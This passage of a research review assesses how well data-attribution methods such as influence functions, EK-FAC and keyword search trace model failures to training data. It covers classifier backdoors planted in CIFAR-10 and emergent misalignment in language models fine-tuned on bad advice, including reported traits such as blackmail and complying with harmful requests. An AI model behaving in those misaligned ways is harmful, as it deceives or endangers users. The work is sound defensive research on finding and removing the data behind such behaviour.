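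However, that property can be a disadvantage for deletion. The first copy in the example has an information gain of 1.20 and the second adds only 0.32, so the greedy algorithm may select an unrelated example instead of the second copy. The justification for the substitution is a proof that the two scores agree when the assumed noise is large, but in that limit both become a sum of squared similarities, which is additive again.

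One experiment tested whether a model would misclassify an example it had previously classified correctly after being retrained without the training examples of the same class that each method ranked highest. The counterfactual-posterior methods flipped the most predictions on images of clothing and slightly more than the best competitor on CIFAR-10. EK-FAC did better on a text task when few examples were removed.

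They also planted backdoors in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a different trigger for each class. Of the 50 images responsible for each class's backdoor, information loss ranked all of them in its top 50, information gain ranked 97% there, and EK-FAC 6%. Ranking images by the similarity of their internal representations in the network found 98.5%, so the result owes much to how similar the poisoned images' representations are.

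These scores ignore labels, so an example gets a higher score for making the model more certain, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The scores are also never negative. The method can suggest which group of examples a prediction depends on, but finding out whether removing them would help requires a harm score or retraining.

### What a ranked list justifies deleting

The sum of several examples' scores doesn't reliably predict how much removing them all will improve the model, and that improvement is the only reason to delete high-scoring examples that have nothing wrong with them. Correcting a wrong label on a high-scoring example doesn't require knowing how its effect combines with those of the others.

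The evidence from logistic regression supports using summed scores to decide which groups to test first, but the evidence from neural networks is weaker. Heo and colleagues found that the correlation between the ordinary sum and the actual effect ranged from strong on MNIST to almost none on harder tasks. They also used the sum to choose examples to add. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the top-ranked 5% of a pool of instructions averaged 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random 5% and 66.9 for a selection that used their interaction term. On small image datasets, the ordinary ranking chose examples from only a few classes, which shows that top-ranked examples can be redundant.

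A careful developer would therefore first group near-duplicates and examples from the same source, including those with modest scores, because an example with copies can have a low score and still contribute to the failure. They would then remove a small batch, retrain and recompute the scores before removing more. If retraining takes too much compute, a method such as *GUDA* can approximate removing a whole group by making the model unlearn it, instead of adding up scores.

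The baseline is again to remove a random group, preferably with the same size and mix of classes as the group being tested. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, includes a comparison with a random group of the same size. In all 75 pairs of models, accuracy fell more after retraining without the sentences identified as indirect evidence for grammatical rules than after retraining without the random group.

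## How well do these methods trace the outputs of language models?

A language model's failure is harder to trace than a classifier's because it is a text rather than a single wrong label. The loss on the correct label measures a classifier's failure, but the loss on a text is a sum over its tokens. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong, but the gradient of the sentence's loss also reflects the topic, the grammar and the phrase "the capital of", so training passages can score highly for reasons unrelated to the mistake. Dangerous advice is even harder to trace because it has no single correct replacement, so someone has to decide what to measure before scoring any training data.

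Training also differs for large language models, which train on trillions of tokens, often process each text only once, and stop long before the loss reaches a minimum. Checking scores by retraining is practical only for small models, or for a short fine-tuning stage that adapts a larger one, so nearly all the evidence about accuracy comes from those two settings.

### Reading the top of the list

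In 2023, Grosse and colleagues became the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They read the highest-scoring training passages for a range of outputs. In smaller models, these passages often just shared words with the output, while in larger models they tended to share its theme. But the scores still depended heavily on surface form. A passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from those in the prompt and output.

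Reading the training passages that a method ranks highly can show only whether the ranking looks sensible. To test more strictly whether it is right, researchers need an output whose source they already know.

### Removing a grammatical pattern

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues built such cases from four patterns of English grammar. They used a parser to find training sentences that contain a pattern, then trained one GPT-2-style model on the full text and another on the text without those sentences. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. If only the first model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the removed sentences are the likely source of that preference, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

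The table gives results for the largest training set. Precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the pattern, and is shown for the best of three influence methods.

| Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Correct choices, full text | Correct choices, pattern removed | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
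| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

The 86% is based on few cases, because Sindlinger and colleagues counted only pairs that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The second model still got 91.3% of the 1,000 "there are" pairs right, perhaps because the parser missed some sentences, so at most 87 pairs could count for this pattern.

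To rank the training sentences, they used both halves of each pair. Let $I(z,s)$ be the estimate of how much training sentence $z$ supports sentence $s$. They sorted by

$$I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the grammatical sentence and $s^-$ the ungrammatical one. The top of the list therefore holds the most helpful sentences, which would have the most negative harm scores. In the pair about the boy, the loss on "The boy hurt" is the same in both sentences, so its contribution cancels and only the choice of pronoun remains. The cancellation is approximate here, because they rescaled every gradient to the same length.

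This contrast was essential for "himself" and for words like "anymore". For the other two patterns, ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well. Someone investigating a wrong answer can often build a similar pair from the model's answer and the correct one, if the two differ by only a few words.

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to choose "himself". The precision figures may so understate how useful the rankings are. They also measure only whether a sentence contains the pattern. The study did not retrain a model with only the top-ranked sentences removed, so some sentences counted as misses may have influenced the model more than some counted as hits.

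### Three influence methods and a keyword search

The three methods differ in how they treat curvature:

- *Gradient similarity* ignores it and takes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.
- *TrackStar*, the method that Chang and colleagues developed for tracing facts, rescales the gradients by a matrix of their average products. It blends in a second matrix computed from the queries, so that directions common to many queries count for less.
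- *K-FAC* approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix layer by layer. Adding EK-FAC's corrected curvatures made little difference in this study.

K-FAC was the most precise on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was the most precise on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. All three used compressed gradients to save memory. Grosse and colleagues had instead compressed the vector for each query. In a small check with 16 pairs per pattern, this implementation of the same formula ranked training sentences noticeably differently. Its rank correlation with the other versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC was between 0.20 and 0.75, although its precision was at most 6 percentage points below the best.

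BM25, the keyword search, found the "himself" sentences with 100% precision, against 30% for the best influence method, but the task suited it. Subtracting the keyword scores of the two sentences leaves only the words that differ, so the search returns sentences containing the right pronoun. BM25 matched the best influence method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two patterns. A keyword search is a good first step when a particular word marks the property of interest.

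### Tracing facts

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a similar test on facts that relate two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first under three different wordings. One model trained on their general corpus and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then removed the sentences that mention both names, and those that mention only one if that name was fairly rare.

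Precision reached at most 35% for the general corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. Of the top ten sentences K-FAC found in Wikipedia, only 19% mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because rescaling the gradients gives extra weight to names in very short texts.

The sentences with one name are not necessarily errors, because frequent mentions of Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital. Removing the supporting sentences had little effect on the model. On the facts that Wikipedia supports, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and 261 facts went from learned to not learned. For most facts, the sentences that state them apparently did not alone determine whether the model gave the answer.

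Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and found the same gap between documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting the relevant fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

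Akyürek and colleagues (2022) provide the cleanest evidence for keyword search. They fine-tuned a model on facts it did not already know, and BM25, a keyword search method, found the source of those facts better than TracIn, which adds up gradient products during training. To find and correct a false statement in the training data, I would therefore search for its words before computing any gradients.

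### Bad advice with wider effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This is a good test for attribution because the fine-tuning dataset is small enough to retrain on many times, and because the connection between the data and the failure is not obvious from their wording.

In *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025), Jaburi and colleagues used influence functions on this problem. They retrained a model without the highest-scoring examples of bad medical advice, which reduced misalignment about as much as removing examples a safety classifier had flagged. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues ran a larger set of tests in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education.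 The model answered each of 44 questions ten times, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned.

These questions have no correct answers to use as targets, so Paulo and colleagues compared the model's own answers with each other. They weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question. If two answers score 1 and 7, their weights are −3 and +3. When the weighted gradients are added, the parts due to features both answers share, such as writing in English or giving advice, largely cancel.

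Models trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence on misalignment lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Each result is an average over 12 training runs, which greatly reduces the noise. EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity.

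The ranking is informative, but deleting examples had little effect because all the remaining ones were bad advice too. Training on a random 5% of the data produced at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. As with the two copies of one mislabelled example, the remaining data can make up for the deleted examples.

Paulo and colleagues also compared influence with harmfulness. They mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with WildGuard, a safety classifier. WildGuard scored 0.9998 at separating the two kinds, where 1 is perfect, and EK-FAC scored 0.917. But EK-FAC's ranking was at least as useful for changing how misaligned the retrained model became, which suggests that the most obviously bad examples are not always the ones that change the model most.

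The rankings also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the other two datasets. Computing scores on a small model to clean the data for a larger one is therefore risky. Paulo and colleagues could not explain what distinguished the influential examples, although these tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong.

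### Measuring a concept instead of a loss

Influence functions that use the loss on a particular answer can pick up the wrong features of that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the training examples were grouped by topic, ordinary influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences among the most influential groups.

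Kowal and colleagues instead measured how strongly the answer activates a concept such as "evil" inside the model. The concept is a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, which researchers find beforehand by, for example, comparing texts with and without the trait. Let $a_v(x)$ be the strength of the activation along that direction for a text $x$. Putting it in place of the failure loss gives the harm score

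$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla a_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The score is positive if removing $z$ would weaken the concept. For the answer about revenge, the top groups were now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the unwanted traits with both influence methods, and did so more reliably with the concept version. Training on only the highest-scoring examples increased the traits. On a dataset of insecure computer code, the model's "evil" rating was near 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset, but about ten times as high after training on only the selected examples.

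They also derived a shortcut that needs no gradients or fine-tuned model. It takes the dot product of $v$ with the activations that a training example produces in the original model. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, not counting the time they need to fit the Hessian. The shortcut sometimes failed when the training data looked nothing like the misbehaviour, as with mistakes in school mathematics.

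On ordinary data, the shortcut did best. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of examples that the shortcut rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. The difference in safety is small on a scale of 100, but this result makes it hard to justify a Hessian calculation for routine filtering.

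Tracing a concept to training data can also turn up documents that did not cause the behaviour on their own. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces such concepts to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The documents may still have helped form the concept during the original training, which fine-tuning cannot test.

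### When removing the flagged data does no better than chance

In most attribution tests, researchers plant an unusual kind of data and then look for it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, instead studied seven habits that a model acquires during ordinary fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and saying that the user's feelings are valid. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and ranked the documents using EK-FAC, methods based on the model's activations, and a language-model judge. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, removing the top-ranked documents generally worked no better than removing random ones.

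The failure is surprising because fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feelings". Even removing every bold marker from the training text did not make the model use bold less often, and training only on programming problems produced most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning documents is responsible, and a ranking will put documents that did not cause the habits first.

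They checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed 6,000 documents:

| Method of choosing documents | Share that were financial advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 68% | 6.1% |
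| Linear classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely improved on random removal. The method based on changes in activations halved the misalignment that remained, even though it found less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did. A judge that reads the documents is the obvious choice when bad data are recognisable as bad. Influence functions are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but this test did not cover that case.

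Filtering training data can reduce a real failure. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a model that began complying with harmful requests during preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Retraining without the examples flagged by classifiers on the model's activations significantly reduced the behaviour. Refusal was also the behaviour Rosser and Lee could change, so this kind of behaviour may depend on fewer examples than general style does.

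### A posterior-based method on misaligned answers

Kreer and colleagues tested the Bayesian influence function on Pythia models, but with ordinary text instead of failures. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested it on failures. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many harmless conversations. The failure set was 71 misaligned answers. For each of 30 groups of 685 training examples, Epifano retrained the model without the group, measured how much less likely the misaligned answers became, and compared this with the sum of the group's scores. These are the rank correlations:

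| Score | 10 groups used to choose the settings | 20 new random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Damped influence function | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Label: bad advice or harmless | 0.15 | 0.04 |

No method did better than chance on the new groups, where random scores would usually give a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44. The high correlations in the first column are misleading because six of those ten groups came from different parts of a gradient ranking, which made them unusually easy to tell apart.

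The test on new groups was hard in the opposite way, because random groups of this size contain about the same amount of bad advice. Even knowing which examples were bad did not help to predict the results. Retraining with another random seed also changed the measured effects considerably, and 67 of the 71 answers were to a single question about gender roles. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the Bayesian influence function can pick out the worst examples, and it gives no reason to prefer that method to EK-FAC.

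Tanno and colleagues tested EWC-influence, their counterfactual-posterior method, only on image classifiers. Applying it to text would require writing good answers for the failure set and fine-tuning on them. The model would then learn the style of those answers as well as their content, so training examples in a different style could get positive harm scores even if they were unrelated to the failure.

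Epifano's main experiment compared deletion with correction. He chose a quarter of the bad medical advice at random and either deleted it or had a language model rewrite it as good advice. The share of misaligned answers was 28.5% originally, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after correction. When he chose half of the bad advice, the share was 26.3% after deletion and 14.1% after correction. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it did not clearly help.

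Influence scores were not a good guide to which examples to correct. Correcting the 685 examples with the highest scores gave 25.1%, about the same as correcting 685 random pieces of bad advice. Correcting the 685 that a language-model judge rated most harmful gave 22.3%. The judge cost a few dollars, while the attribution stage took nearly 12 hours on a high-end GPU. Scores designed to predict the effect of deleting an example can be low for one that is harmless to keep but useful to correct.

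Replacing answers also worked better than deleting them in a study of a Gemini model, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). According to Epifano, replacing the answers to a small set of prompts with another model's answers removed two of three unwanted traits, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Two traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the model that had written the fine-tuning answers. Such traits may be spread thinly across everything that model wrote.

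### Attribution as a guide to pretraining

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A ranking of documents by influence applies only to the model it was computed for, so they want researchers to identify what the influential documents have in common, turn that into a rule for selecting data, and test the rule on new text. When researchers compare the rule with simpler filters, both should get the same total compute, and the rule's total should include the attribution used to find it.

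Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to study toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

Whole documents were too coarse a unit for tracing toxicity, because high scores often came from common function words or from isolated tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalised the model for learning the tokens they selected, about 2% of the total. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, while the models stayed about as fluent as before. Tokens selected with the small model also reduced toxicity in the larger ones.

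This is the best result for influence functions on unwanted language, but it does not yet meet Matlin and colleagues' standard. All the models were trained on the same text, so the experiment did not show whether the rule carries over to new data. It also did not account for the compute EK-FAC used when measuring the benefit, or show that a simple toxicity classifier would have done worse with the same budget.

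Matlin and colleagues' standard is better suited to preparing the next training run than to explaining a finished model. They point out that data that helped a model learn an ability may add little afterward, while other data become useful only later. A passage's high harm score in one model is therefore not enough reason to exclude it from the next model's training data.
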